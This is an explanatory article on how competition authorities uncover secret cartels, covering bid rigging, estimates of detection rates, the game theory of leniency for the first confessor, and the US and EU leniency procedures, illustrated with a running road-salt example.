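# How competition authorities uncover secret cartels: leniency for the first to confess, and statistical screens

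## What a secret cartel is and why it is hard to find

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, limit output or divide customers. The firms behave like a single seller, and their customers pay more, often for years. Competition authorities, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), enforce the law against cartels. For a long time they mostly waited for customers or employees to complain. They now also offer leniency, which is full or partial release from penalties for a cartel member that confesses and cooperates. In addition, they search price and bid data for patterns that are rare under honest competition.

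The OECD (2025), an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, calls these agreements "hard core cartels" to distinguish them from legal cooperation, such as a joint venture whose partners have to agree on some terms. All 38 jurisdictions that answered its 2024 survey treat hard core cartels as illegal even without proof that they harmed the market. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show what prices would otherwise have been, but they still have to prove that the agreement existed, which is difficult because its members have taken care to hide it.

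### The forms of collusion

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are the only suppliers of road salt to ten towns. Each town buys 10,000 tonnes in an ordinary winter. It costs either firm £40 to dig and deliver a tonne, and the price settles at £60 when they compete.

The simplest agreement is price fixing, in which both firms agree not to quote below £72. They could instead agree on a maximum discount or a common surcharge, which has the same effect. Under market allocation, Alder takes the five northern towns, Birch takes the five southern ones, and neither sells in the other's territory. They do not need to discuss a price, because each town now has only one seller. They could also limit output, with each firm digging less salt until scarcity pushes the price up.

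Bid rigging is collusion over a tender, in which a buyer invites sealed bids and normally takes the lowest. Alder and Birch decide in advance who will win. If Alder is to win at £72 a tonne, Birch may submit a cover bid of £78, which is meant to lose and makes the tender look competitive. Birch may instead stay away or withdraw a bid it has already made, which is called bid suppression. Over several winters the firms may take turns winning, which is called bid rotation. Rotation usually needs cover bids or suppression at each tender to ensure that the chosen firm wins, so the same cartel often uses all three methods. The loser may receive the next contract, a subcontract or cash in return.

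The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the CMA fined ten British demolition and asbestos-removal firms more than £60 million in 2023 over 19 contracts together worth more than £150 million. One firm sent its own pricing document to a rival with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this", and told a second rival to go 10% to 12% above. Five of the firms took part in arrangements under which the winner would compensate the losers, in one instance with more than £500,000.

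A buyer is unlikely to notice the collusion. A cover bid can be complete, well presented and plausibly priced, and an official who handles one contract has no other tenders to compare it with. When the same firms collude across several public bodies, each body's officials see only part of the pattern.

### Why matching prices do not prove a cartel

If an investigator finds both salt firms charging £72, the firms may have agreed on that price. But fuel costs may have risen for both, or Birch may have published a new price list and Alder may have followed, knowing that Birch would match any cut within a week. Economists call that last case tacit collusion. It can hurt buyers as much as a cartel does, but each firm has made its own decision using public information, and a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its rival's published prices.

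In both EU and American law, the offence is the agreement, and parallel prices are at most a clue that one exists. Chambers' *Cartels 2024* (2024), a guide for practising lawyers, explains that Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", a looser category for coordination that falls short of a formal agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 requires a contract, combination or conspiracy.

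Authorities find this burden hard to meet. Sweden's authority told the OECD that it had struggled to prove that signs of coordinated behaviour amounted to an agreement or concerted practice, for instance when competitors coordinate through a shared supplier or customer. Slovenia's authority complained that the standards of evidence were too demanding. Ireland's competition statute did not mention bid rigging until 2022, so the authority first had to show a court that a rigged tender was a form of price fixing or market sharing.

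Testimony from a cartel insider is much stronger proof than statistics. An economist can testify that certain prices would be unlikely under competition, but the defence can hire another economist to dispute this. Someone who attended the cartel's meetings can say who came, what price they agreed on and who kept the notes. In the case of a cartel among suppliers of galvanised steel water tanks, which the CMA punished in 2016, a witness said that "we had to come up with a specific price agreement".

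Authorities have also depended on other people to learn that a cartel existed. *Corporate Leniency Programs and the Role of the Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2006) cites a count of 49 American price-fixing cases from 1963 to 1972, of which the Antitrust Division's own investigations uncovered two. Customers, competitors outside the cartel and unrelated government inquiries were more common sources. The count predates both leniency and data screening, so it is a baseline for those tools, not a guide to present practice.

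### The cartel's own problem

Cartel members cannot trust one another, which makes secrecy harder to keep. In the salt example, each firm earns £32 on a tonne at a price of £72 and sells 50,000 tonnes, for a profit of £1.6 million a year. If Alder secretly offers £60 while Birch holds to £72, Alder wins nine of the ten towns (one stays with its usual supplier out of habit) and earns £20 on each of 90,000 tonnes, or £1.8 million. Birch's profit falls to £320,000. If both charge £60, they split the market again and earn £1 million each.

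| Yearly profit | Birch keeps to £72 | Birch cuts to £60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps to £72 | Alder £1.6m, Birch £1.6m | Alder £0.32m, Birch £1.8m |
| Alder cuts to £60 | Alder £1.8m, Birch £0.32m | Alder £1.0m, Birch £1.0m |

Alder earns more by cutting its price, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Neither can sue the other for breaking the deal, because no court enforces an illegal contract. If they sold salt for only one winter, the cartel would fail.

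The agreement can last if the firms sell salt over many winters. Alder gains £200,000 in the year it cheats, but if Birch responds by going back to £60 for good, Alder gives up £600,000 in every year after that. The threat works only if Birch finds out about the cheating, which is hard with salt. When Birch's sales drop by a third, the cause may be a mild winter or cheating by Alder. To tell which, Birch needs Alder's sales figures and some reason to believe them. Costs also change, so the firms have to meet again to reset the price. Some schemes need less checking. If the firms have divided the towns between them, Birch only has to notice an Alder lorry in the south, and if they rig a public tender, the buyer usually announces the winner.

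All this policing leaves evidence. According to the CMA, the four main suppliers of the water tanks held secret meetings from 2005 to 2012. They drew up a list of customers and marked each one A, B or C to show which supplier would get it. At first they agreed on discounts, and later on fixed price lists. When a contractor asked for bids, the designated supplier could take an agreed percentage off the guide price, while the others took off less so that they would lose. The scheme left a customer list, a price guide and people who had used both, and the CMA secretly recorded one of the meetings. In the demolition case, the compensation payments left a paper trail, which some firms tried to cover with false invoices.

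An investigator who knows where to look can find a good deal of evidence, but it is hard to know that a cartel exists. Rigged bids may also contain statistical traces of collusion, since a bid designed to lose need not reflect the bidder's real costs.

### Who punishes cartels, and how

The European Commission punishes firms and has no power to imprison anyone. It may fine a company up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover for one infringement, as Chambers notes. The United Kingdom has the same 10% ceiling for companies, but it can also disqualify people from running a company for up to 15 years and, in the most serious criminal cases, imprison them for up to five years. A colluding firm may also lose access to public contracts for up to five years. Use of these powers is modest. Since 2014 the CMA has completed seven bid-rigging cases, with fines of more than £129 million on 31 companies,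 14 director disqualifications and two criminal convictions.

The United States prosecutes cartels as crimes and sends individuals to prison. In one case the OECD cites, a court sentenced a contract manager at California's transport department to 49 months in prison and about $985,000 in restitution for his part in rigging improvement and repair contracts. Two contractors received 45 and 78 months. Those sentences also punished bribery, so they overstate the penalty for bid rigging alone. Prison is less common elsewhere. In the OECD's survey, 45% of jurisdictions can imprison individuals for cartel conduct and 63% can fine them.

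Customers can then sue for follow-on damages, which is compensation sought after or alongside the public case. American courts must triple the damages if a firm loses at trial, but most firms settle first, and Harrington reports that they typically settled for roughly the actual loss. He also cites a calculation by the economist John Connor that public and private recoveries from international cartels in the United States since 1990 came to only 115% of the damage done. In most other countries, the right to sue exists in law but means little in practice. When the OECD asked for the number of private actions over five years, no respondent could give a figure.

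### How many cartels are ever caught

The CMA stated in 2026 that research suggests fewer than one cartel in five is ever detected by competition authorities. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so any such figure must be inferred from the detected ones, and economists have tried two main ways of doing this.

In *Price Fixing* (1991), Bryant and Eckard estimated a cartel's yearly risk of discovery from the lifespans of cartels that American authorities had uncovered between 1961 and 1988. If every cartel runs the same risk λ of discovery each year, lifespans follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ years, so shorter average lifespans among the caught cartels imply a higher risk. They estimated the risk at 13% to 17% a year. Combe, Monnier and Legal applied the method to Europe in *Cartels* (2008) and got about 13%. In *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (2019), García-Verdugo,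 Merino and Martín used it on 70 cartels that the Spanish authority had ruled on between 2011 and 2018. Those cartels had lasted 9.4 years on average, and the estimated yearly risk was 10.7%.

The model assumes that discovery is the only way a cartel can end, but real cartels also collapse when a member cheats or a new competitor arrives. The average lifespan of cartels therefore reflects the yearly chance of ending for any reason, which is why García-Verdugo and colleagues call their figure an upper limit on the chance of detection.

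How long cartels last does not by itself show what share of them authorities catch. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* puts the yearly chance of an American cartel ending, through discovery or collapse, at 17%, which implies an average life of about six years. If discovery accounts for 3.4 percentage points of this and collapse for 13.6, authorities catch one cartel in five, leaving aside those that come to light after they have ended. If the two figures are swapped, authorities catch four in five, but the average life is the same.

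Caught cartels may also differ from the rest. If cartels differ mainly in how easily they fall apart, the average caught cartel is older than the average cartel, because the stable ones survive long enough for an authority to find them. If they differ mainly in how easy they are to find, the average caught cartel is younger, because the conspicuous ones are caught early. Harrington and Wei judged this bias to be limited and concluded that the average lifespan might be up to 10% too high or 15% too low. Adjusting for that range puts the Spanish figure at 9.1% to 11.7%, which is still the chance of a cartel ending for any reason.

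The second method comes from ecology. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a pond by netting 100, marking them and putting them back. If 20 of the next 100 caught are marked, the first catch was about a fifth of the fish, so the pond holds about 500. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi 2011, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2014) applies this method to firms caught by the European Commission. Its data cover 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders, in 110 cases from 1984 to 2005. Because firms merge, stop colluding or leave the market, the paper uses a version of the method that allows members of the population to disappear. This version estimates the yearly chance of being caught but not the total number of colluding firms. That chance was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%.

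Ormosi also reads his figures as upper limits, because firms that have never been caught are presumably harder to catch. García-Verdugo and colleagues relay the objection that his method does not allow for firms that stop colluding and later start again. The model counts the years when such a firm was not colluding as successful evasion, which would bias his estimate downward. It also cannot distinguish firms that have reformed from firms that have learned to hide, and about 70% of firms could no longer be caught in the year after their first capture.

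The CMA's "fewer than one fifth" is based on this work, and Ormosi's own abstract describes the result the same way. But he estimated the chance of discovery in a given year, not the share of cartels ever caught. A cartel with a true 15% risk of discovery each year would have a 62% chance of being found over six years. The CMA also acknowledges in a footnote that the figure draws on firms already known to have colluded. The share caught may well be one in five, or even lower, given how many cartels must end undiscovered, but the studies support only the narrower claim that most active cartels go undiscovered in any given year.

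Even the narrower claim affects how large a fine must be to deter a cartel. García-Verdugo and colleagues calculate that a fine F deters if F ≥ Δπ/λ, where Δπ is the firm's yearly illicit profit and λ is the yearly chance of detection. Alder gains £600,000 a year from the cartel, so the fine would have to be £5.6 million at the Spanish λ of 10.7%, and nearly £18 million at a λ of 3.4%. Alder's whole turnover is £3.6 million, so a cap of 10% of turnover would limit its fine to £360,000. A conglomerate that sold salt as a sideline would face a far higher cap. Damages could take back £600,000 for each year of the cartel, but only if every town found out and sued. Legislators who will not raise F that far can still try to raise λ by offering immunity to the first member that confesses.

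## Writing an amnesty rule that makes confession the best choice

An offer of immunity raises the chance of detection only if some cartel member expects to do better by taking it. The US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division made the first such offer in 1978, and few companies accepted. The Division rewrote the offer in 1993. *Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Cards* (Robinson, 2007) reports that applications then rose from about one a year to an average of two a month. The two versions differ mainly in how much a company could know, before it confessed, about what would happen to it afterwards.

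### The 1978 policy

Klawiter (2019) recounts in *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* that the idea came from a leading antitrust defence lawyer, who offered the Division evidence of a cartel it knew nothing about. In return, the Division agreed not to prosecute the lawyer's client or its executives. John Shenefield, who then headed the Division, made the bargain a general policy and announced it in October 1978.

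Only the first member to come forward could receive immunity, and only if it did so before the Division had detected the cartel. The confession had to come from the company, not just from an individual executive. According to Robinson, the Division then considered whether it would soon have found the cartel anyway, whether the company had stopped colluding promptly, how candid it had been, what part it had played, and whether it had repaid its victims or meant to. The Division did not explain how much weight each factor carried, and even a company that satisfied all of them was not guaranteed immunity.

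A company's lawyer could not predict some of the answers, such as whether the Division would soon have found the cartel anyway, because that depended on what was in the Division's own files. The company therefore had to hand over proof of its crime before it learned whether it would be prosecuted.

Shenefield (1979), in *Compliance Programs as Viewed from the Antitrust Division*, admitted that far fewer companies had come forward than he expected. Lawyers were telling their clients that the Antitrust Division could not be trusted and that the conditions were a way of taking the offer back. He replied that in the only two cases so far, the Division had not charged the confessors, while every other conspirator had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. This did not persuade many lawyers. In *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2004), the Division's director of criminal enforcement,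 counted one application a year until 1993, none of which exposed an international cartel.

### What the 1993 revision made certain

Anne Bingaman, who took over the Division in 1993, thought that lawyers' inability to guarantee their clients immunity was holding the policy back. She announced three changes in her first formal speech, *Antitrust Enforcement, Some Initial Thoughts and Actions* (1993), and the Division published the new text with the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes at American Bar Association Conference* (1993).

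Immunity became automatic for a company that reports a cartel before any investigation has begun and meets six conditions. The Division must have heard nothing about the cartel from anyone else. The company must have stopped taking part promptly once it discovered the cartel, it must confess fully and keep cooperating, and the confession must come from the company itself. It must repay its victims where possible, and it must not have coerced others or clearly been the leader or originator. This removed the risk that a prosecutor would hear the confession and then charge the company anyway. Under the new text, the Division also no longer asked whether it would have found the cartel soon, only whether it had already received information about it.

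A company that comes forward after an investigation has begun can now qualify for immunity too, provided that it is the first to qualify and the Division does not yet have enough evidence to convict it. Under the old policy, a company might confess, learn that the Division had opened an investigation the day before, and get nothing for its evidence. The Division must still judge that immunity would be fair to the others, so it keeps some discretion, and this test is harder to meet the closer the Division is to having a case. The change also helps the Division get evidence from abroad. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Morrison Foerster Partner Lisa Phelan on Corporate Leniency and Whistleblower Rewards*, Phelan explains that American prosecutors cannot subpoena documents held in a foreign country, but a cooperating company can bring them over voluntarily.

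The last change concerned employees. A company that confesses relies on its employees' testimony, and its best witnesses are the people who fixed the prices. In 1978 the Division had promised only to consider immunity for them. Since 1993, when a company qualifies for automatic immunity, every director, officer and employee who admits involvement and cooperates also escapes prosecution. This means executives no longer have to block a confession to stay out of prison. If the company qualifies only by the later route, the Division decides about each employee separately.

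A year later the Division gave employees a way to confess without their employer. Under the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy for Individuals*, the Division will not charge a person who reports a cartel it has not heard of, cooperates fully, and neither coerced others nor led the scheme. Hammond gives the example of a secretary who tells her company's general counsel that she has been faxing draft price lists to a competitor for her boss. The company's managers had no part in the scheme and could try to bury the matter. But the boss may go to the Division to save himself, especially if the company fires him, and the secretary may go if a relative persuades her that she could be charged. If either does, the company could end up without immunity. Few individuals apply, and Hammond judges the policy by how many corporate applications it prompts.

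Companies were slow to use the new policy. Klawiter recalls that defence lawyers saw little reason to use it while they expected corporate fines to stay under $10 million, and that they changed their minds in October 1996, when the Division obtained a $100 million fine from the food company Archer Daniels Midland.

The promise also depended on the Division's reputation for keeping it. The Division tried to expel the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen from the programme in 2004 because it concluded that the company had kept colluding for months after its own lawyer raised the alarm. In 2014 it charged the bank UBS, a leniency applicant in an investigation of rigged interest rates, with a different crime. In 2017 it published answers to common questions which, as Klawiter reads them, confined leniency to antitrust crimes and let the Division exclude highly culpable employees in some cases. Klawiter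 blames a later fall in applications partly on these steps and partly on other causes, such as the loss of experienced prosecutors. He represents companies that apply, so he has an interest in the argument. The Division has since replaced the 1993 text, but according to the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* (2025) page, it will judge each applicant under the version in force when that applicant secured its place in the queue.

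### The confession game

Simple arithmetic shows why certainty, fines and damages all matter. Suppose a cartel has two members, and each has overcharged its customers by 20. A convicted member pays a fine of 100 and treble damages of 60. If both stay silent, the authority still has a 15% chance of convicting them, so each firm pays 0.15 × 160 = 24 on average.

Immunity cancels a firm's fine but not the damages it owes. If the firm would still owe treble damages of 60 after confessing, it does better to stay silent, but if it would owe only single damages of 20, it does better to confess.

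This assumes that the authority always keeps its word. If there is a chance r that it refuses immunity after a confession, a confessor who owes single damages pays 20 + 140r on average, and confession beats silence only if r is below 3%. Under a discretionary policy like that of 1978, lawyers could easily have thought r was higher.

The confessor also gives up the cartel's future profits. Call the fine F, single damages D, the chance of conviction p, the damages that a confessor owes K, and the extra profit that the firm expects from a cartel that survives V. A silent firm keeps V only if it escapes conviction, so confession pays when

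K + (1 − p)V < p(F + 3D).

With K = 20, the left side is 20 + 0.85V and the right side is 24, so the firm confesses only if V is below 4.7. If the salt suppliers Alder and Birch have colluded for five years, and damages of 20 represent five years of extra profit, then 4.7 is about fourteen months of extra profit. A firm that expects the cartel to last longer than that will stay silent. The rule therefore works best on cartels that are already failing or under suspicion.

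Hammond argues that a leniency programme needs severe sanctions, a real fear of detection and predictable treatment, which correspond in the game to a large F, a large p and an r close to zero. F is the easiest of the three to raise by legislation. If the fine were 10 rather than 100, the expected cost of silence would be only 0.15 × 70 = 10.5, and even a confessor who owed single damages would have done better to stay silent. That fits Klawiter's account of why lawyers waited until 1996.

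### Cutting the confessor's damages

The remaining obstacle was K, the damages a confessor owed its customers. A company that confessed to the Division also showed its customers whom to sue, and before 2004 American law gave it no relief from treble damages. In June 2004 Congress passed the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA) as part of *Public Law 108-237*. ACPERA limits what customers can recover from a confessor to the actual damages on its own sales.

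That limit ends the trebling, cutting K in the game from 60 to 20. It also frees the confessor from joint and several liability, the rule that lets customers collect the whole cartel's damages from any one member. Without ACPERA, customers in the game could pursue the confessor for the full 120 that the two firms owe after trebling. The other members remain liable for whatever the confessor does not pay.

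To keep this protection, the confessor must help the customers who sue it. It must give them a full account of the facts, hand over all relevant documents and do its best to make its employees available for interviews and testimony. A judge decides whether it has done enough. The cap does not apply when a state sues over its own losses. ACPERA also increased the penalties that a company and its employees risk by staying silent, raising the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and the maximum prison term from three years to ten. Congress first set the damages rules to expire after five years, but made them permanent in 2020.

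The law had little effect on applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 78 applications in the six years before the law and 81 in the six years after (*Criminal Cartel Enforcement*, 2011). One likely reason is that K was less than 60 in practice. Defendants typically settled for roughly the actual loss, so the law may have given confessors a protection that many already had.

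GAO did find that more of the successful applicants were reporting cartels the Division had not known about, as the game predicts. Leaving V aside, a confessor who owes treble damages comes forward only if p is above 37.5%, while one who owes single damages comes forward if p is above 12.5%. The law therefore newly attracts firms between those thresholds, which the authority is not yet close to catching. Still, this was a shift in the mix of about 80 applications, and penalties rose at the same time, so it is weak evidence for any one cause.

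### Fear of conviction and fear of a rival

So far each firm has assumed that the other will stay silent. If the other confesses, conviction is certain and a silent firm pays 160. If both confess, suppose that each has an even chance of getting there first. The average cost to a firm, leaving future profits aside, is then:

| | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 24 | 160 |
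| Firm confesses, would owe treble damages | 60 | 110 |
| Firm confesses, would owe single damages | 20 | 90 |

With single damages, a firm pays less by confessing, whatever its rival does. With treble damages, its best choice is to do the same as its rival. Two firms that trust each other can therefore both stay silent, but a firm should confess if it thinks its rival is more than 42% likely to do so.

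With single damages, future profits can make silence worthwhile again if each firm trusts the other to stay silent. If V is 10, joint silence costs each firm only 24 − 8.5 = 15.5, which is less than the 20 it would pay for confessing. But a firm should still confess first if it thinks the chance of its rival confessing is above 6%. If it would owe treble damages, the threshold rises to 47%. The damages cap therefore matters most when cartel members have begun to doubt one another.

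In *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* (2013), Harrington separated these two motives, the fear of conviction and the fear that a rival will apply first. In his model, each firm has its own information about how likely the authority is to convict without a confessor. The authority can encourage applications by increasing the fear that a rival will apply first. A firm that knows of damaging evidence must consider whether its rival knows of it too, so the evidence can start a race to confess even when neither firm would have confessed without fear of the other.

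*Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through an Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2000) describes a cartel whose five members call an emergency meeting. One does not turn up or return calls, and the other four cannot tell whether he has missed his plane or gone to the government. Whoever reaches the Antitrust Division second will face full prosecution, even if only a few hours behind the first.

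Firms' fear that a rival will confess still depends on some fear of conviction, because if p were zero nobody would have a reason to go first. Most theoretical models treat p as fixed, but *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang 2015) lets it change with the authority's workload. Every confession creates a case, leaving an authority with a fixed budget fewer people to pursue cartels that nobody has confessed to. In the game, if p falls from 15% to 10%, silence costs 16, and even a firm that would owe only single damages if it confessed stays quiet.

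*Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012) finds that a leniency programme can leave an economy with more cartels if confessions take as much work to prosecute as other cases and penalties are low. The harm comes from stable cartels, whose members trust one another and worry mainly about detection. Members of unstable cartels worry that another member will confess first, so those cartels break up sooner. The programme reduces the number of cartels if confessions take little enough work to handle. These results come from a model, but they give authorities a good reason to keep finding cartels by other means.

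### Who may confess, and on what terms

The United States gives immunity to one firm per cartel. The EU gives full immunity to the first and, as Hammond described its rules in 2004, reductions of up to 50% to others that cooperate. Rewarding later confessors reduces the penalty for losing the race to confess. In the game with V at 10 and single damages for the confessor, a 50% discount for the runner-up raises the suspicion needed to trigger a confession from 6% to 9%. But the discount also gives the authority a second witness, who can corroborate the first and may hold documents the first lacks. The United States can reward the second company too. Robinson reports that it could get 30% to 35% off its fine through a plea bargain, which the Division treats as separate from leniency.

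Generous discounts are more dangerous when every firm can get them. Suppose firms pay no damages, and the 15% risk of conviction consists of a 30% chance of a raid and a 50% chance that the raid yields enough evidence. With a fine of 100, the expected fine from colluding is 15. If the authority takes 70% off the fine of any firm that confesses, no firm will confess before a raid, because 30 is more than the expected fine of 15, but every firm will confess after one, when the expected fine has risen to 50. The expected fine from colluding therefore falls to 0.3 × 30 = 9, so joining a cartel costs less than it would without the discount.

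Giving full immunity only to the first firm to confess avoids this flaw. After a raid, both firms race to confess. One pays nothing and the other pays 100, so each still pays 50 on average and the expected fine stays at 15. Before a raid, a firm that plans to undercut its partners can also confess and pay nothing, which makes cheating on the cartel more attractive. A partial discount would not help such a firm, because confessing would cost it 30.

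Motta and Polo's *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003), which began the theoretical work on the subject, makes the general point that reduced fines can encourage collusion by lowering its expected cost, but also make convictions more likely and bring cartels to an end. It concludes that an authority with limited resources may still want to offer reduced fines. In the example, the 70% discount doubles the share of raids that end in conviction. Whether that outweighs the lower expected cost of joining a cartel depends on how many firms were hesitating to join.

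Partial leniency had a different drawback under the EU's first leniency rules, from 1996. A firm that reported an unknown cartel could expect a reduction in its fine of between 75% and 100%, and only if it brought "decisive evidence". Hammond objected that a firm could not predict which figure it would get or whether its evidence would count as decisive. He pointed to the graphite electrode cartel, in which the American confessor had been a minor member that missed the key meetings. Its information was still enough for search warrants, and the other six conspirators pleaded guilty and paid nearly $300 million. The EU moved to full immunity for the first confessor in 2002.

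A raid makes firms more willing to confess. With damages restored and p at 50%, silence costs 80, and a firm that can be first to confess and owe single damages will do so unless V is above 120. Before the raid, that limit was 4.7. Hammond describes how Rhône-Poulenc applied for immunity after the Division had been investigating vitamin makers for more than two years and had begun to get leads on the largest markets. Rhône-Poulenc paid no fine, while its partners Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF paid $500 million and $225 million.

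The objection to granting amnesty after a raid is that firms will wait for one before they confess, as Bingaman acknowledged in 1993. This objection has less force when only one firm can win amnesty. If both firms would race to confess after a raid, each pays 90 on average, so waiting costs 0.3 × 90 = 27, which is more than the 24 that silence costs when the authority refuses late confessions. Waiting is attractive only to a firm that is sure it would win, since it expects to pay only 0.3 × 20 = 6. Motta and Polo favoured keeping the offer open after an investigation starts, because in their model a firm that chose to collude has no new reason to confess until then, so an offer that closes earlier achieves nothing.

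**Ringleaders.** Many people find it unjust that the organiser of a cartel should go free while the firms it recruited are fined. The threat of losing immunity may also make firms reluctant to start cartels. But if the leader cannot receive immunity, every other member knows that it will never confess. Suppose that Alder organised the salt cartel and is excluded. Birch then has no rival to fear. With V at 10, confessing would cost Birch 20 and silence 15.5, so it stays silent. Excluding the leader also discourages a confession from the firm that tends to know the most.

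The Division responded by reading its rule narrowly. Hammond explains that the rule excludes a firm only if it was clearly the single ringleader, so if two firms led a cartel of five, all five can apply. The EU's rules at the time excluded any firm that had been "an" instigator, which could rule out several. The narrow reading also has critics. Klawiter notes that small car-parts makers complained that large companies had coerced them into cartels and then secured immunity by reporting them.

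**Repeat offenders.** Excluding firms with a previous conviction raises the same difficulty, since other firms have less reason to fear that a partner will confess if it cannot get immunity. It would also shut out many potential witnesses, since repeat offenders were common in Ormosi's European data. The Division took the opposite approach with a policy called Amnesty Plus. A company that is too late for immunity in one cartel can report a second, receive immunity for that one, and get a further reduction in its fine for the first. If it doesn't report the second cartel and the Division finds it, prosecutors ask for a heavier sentence. The chemical company Hoechst paid $12 million on affected sales of $17 million after missing such a chance.

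Even so, some companies refuse to confess. Roche pleaded guilty in a citric acid cartel in 1997. The Division told Roche it was also investigating vitamins, but Roche denied everything and kept leading the vitamin cartel. A company with large profits at stake and confidence in its partners may decide that silence is worth the risk. The opposite worry is that a firm colluding in many markets can keep reducing its penalty for one cartel by confessing to another. Klawiter reports that a few large car-parts makers did this so often that smaller firms resented it, though those confessions produced the largest investigation in antitrust history.

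**Cash rewards.** Immunity can at best reduce a confessor's fine to zero, which is not enough to make confession pay when V is large. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) proposes rewarding the first confessor out of the fines collected from the others, and finds that this could in theory deter cartels completely with limited fines. In the game, giving the confessor the rival's fine of 100 raises the value of V at which confession still pays from 4.7 to 122. Cartel members cannot profit as a group by taking turns confessing if the reward never exceeds the fines that the others pay, because the money only moves between them and their customers can still sue.

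*The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2006) also favours rewards over reduced fines and extends the idea to employees. If the authority pays anyone who brings proof, a colluding company has to pay every employee who could provide it as much to stay silent. With ten such employees and a reward of 5 each, that costs 50, which is more than most of the cartels in the game could afford. The drawback is that the defence can tell a jury that the main witness stands to be paid for a conviction.

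## Handling a confession or an employee's tip

Suppose Alder and Birch sell their road salt in the United States, and Alder's general counsel learns on a Monday that a sales manager has been rigging bids with Birch. Only the first company to confess can escape prosecution, so the lawyer has to claim that place before anyone at Alder knows how far the scheme went. The Antitrust Division explains what happens next in its leniency policy of April 2022, its questions and answers of January 2023 and its model letters, which the Department of Justice publishes together.

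### One application, step by step

Alder's lawyer emails the Division's leniency address or leaves a voicemail. The lawyer has to name the client, describe the conduct in general terms and identify the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether anyone else has reported the cartel. If nobody has, the Division gives Alder a marker, which holds its place in the queue for a limited time while it gathers evidence. At this point Alder needs some sign of a crime but not proof. A first marker commonly lasts 30 days, and the Division can extend it if the lawyers are making progress. If Birch calls on Tuesday, Birch is too late unless Alder drops out or fails to qualify.

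Alder must also have reported the cartel promptly after discovering it, a requirement the Justice Department announced in 2022 in *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. A company counts as having discovered a cartel when its board or one of its lawyers first learns of the conduct, and it has to prove that it did not delay. The company may take some time to check whether a suspicion is true. But if Alder's lawyers confirm the cartel, quietly end it and hope that nobody finds out, Alder can no longer qualify for leniency.

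This duty encourages a company that has just found a cartel to report quickly, but it removes the reason to confess for a company that has already waited. Suppose Alder's previous general counsel found the scheme two years ago and hid it. If Alder now expects the Division to refuse immunity because of the delay, confessing will be as bad for it as a conviction, so it will stay silent. The safest course is to call early, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Daniel Glad, who leads the Division's criminal enforcement, advised companies in September 2026 to ask for a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish their own investigation.

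While the marker lasts, Alder's lawyers interview staff and search phones and files. They then give the Division a proffer, an outline of what the documents show and what the witnesses would say. Lawyers often phrase it hypothetically, so the company has admitted nothing if the talks fail. The Division uses the proffer to decide whether the conduct was a crime that the policy covers, and whether Alder coerced Birch or clearly led the scheme. It also decides whether Alder can have automatic leniency (Type A) or, if the Division had already heard of the cartel, only discretionary leniency (Type B).

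If the Division is satisfied, it signs a conditional leniency letter, promising not to prosecute Alder for the cartel as long as Alder's account is true and Alder keeps cooperating. By this stage Alder needs a concrete plan for repaying its customers. The letter binds only the Antitrust Division, so another part of the Justice Department could still charge Alder with fraud over the same bids. In March 2026 the department adopted a single policy on self-reporting for all corporate crimes except antitrust. *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Criminal Enforcement Daniel Glad Delivers Remarks*, from May 2026, explains that a company can now resolve its antitrust crime through leniency and any fraud through the new policy.

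Alder then hands over its documents and makes its employees available for interviews, and some may have to testify. Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment* reports that in September 2025 another senior official, Omeed Assefi, suggested the Division might soon limit leniency to applicants who testify before a grand jury and, if necessary, at trial. Alder can lose its protection if it lies, destroys documents or keeps colluding. If only the sales manager lies, the Division can withdraw his protection and leave the company's in place.

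The Division sends a final leniency letter once the investigation and any trials have ended. By then, Alder must have improved its compliance programme and repaid its customers, usually by settling their lawsuits. This can take years, during which Alder's immunity remains conditional.

### The European Commission's procedure

An applicant to the European Commission goes through similar stages. It can ask for a marker, it receives conditional immunity in writing if its evidence is good enough, and it must cooperate until the case ends. It must also stop colluding, unless the Commission asks it to continue for a while so that the other members do not suspect a raid. The main differences are in the treatment of later applicants and of the applicant's employees.

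| | US Antitrust Division | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Later applicants | No leniency, but a plea bargain can reduce the fine | 30–50% off for the next firm, 20–30% for the one after, up to 20% for the rest |
| Firms barred from immunity | Those that coerced others or clearly led the cartel | Those that coerced others |
| Employees | Automatic protection under Type A | The Commission cannot punish them, and EU law obliges member states to protect an immunity applicant's staff |
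| Customers | The company must repay them | No duty to repay, but customers can sue |
| When immunity becomes final | In a letter after any trials end | In the decision that fines the other members |

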